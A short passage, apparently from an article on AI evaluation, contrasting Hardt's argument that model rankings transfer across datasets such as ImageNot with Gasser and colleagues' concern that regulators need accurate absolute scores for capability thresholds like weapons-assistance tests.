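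Much of the disagreement between Hardt and Gasser's group comes from the different uses they have in mind. Hardt argues that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while scores don't. When researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images as unlike ImageNet as possible, the main models of the ImageNet era ranked in the same order on it. A reliable ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two designs, even if every score is inflated. Gasser and colleagues are writing about oversight, and a regulator often needs to know whether a model is above or below a threshold. If a test of how much help models can give with weapons underestimates ten models, it may rank them correctly while the most capable is already over the threshold.
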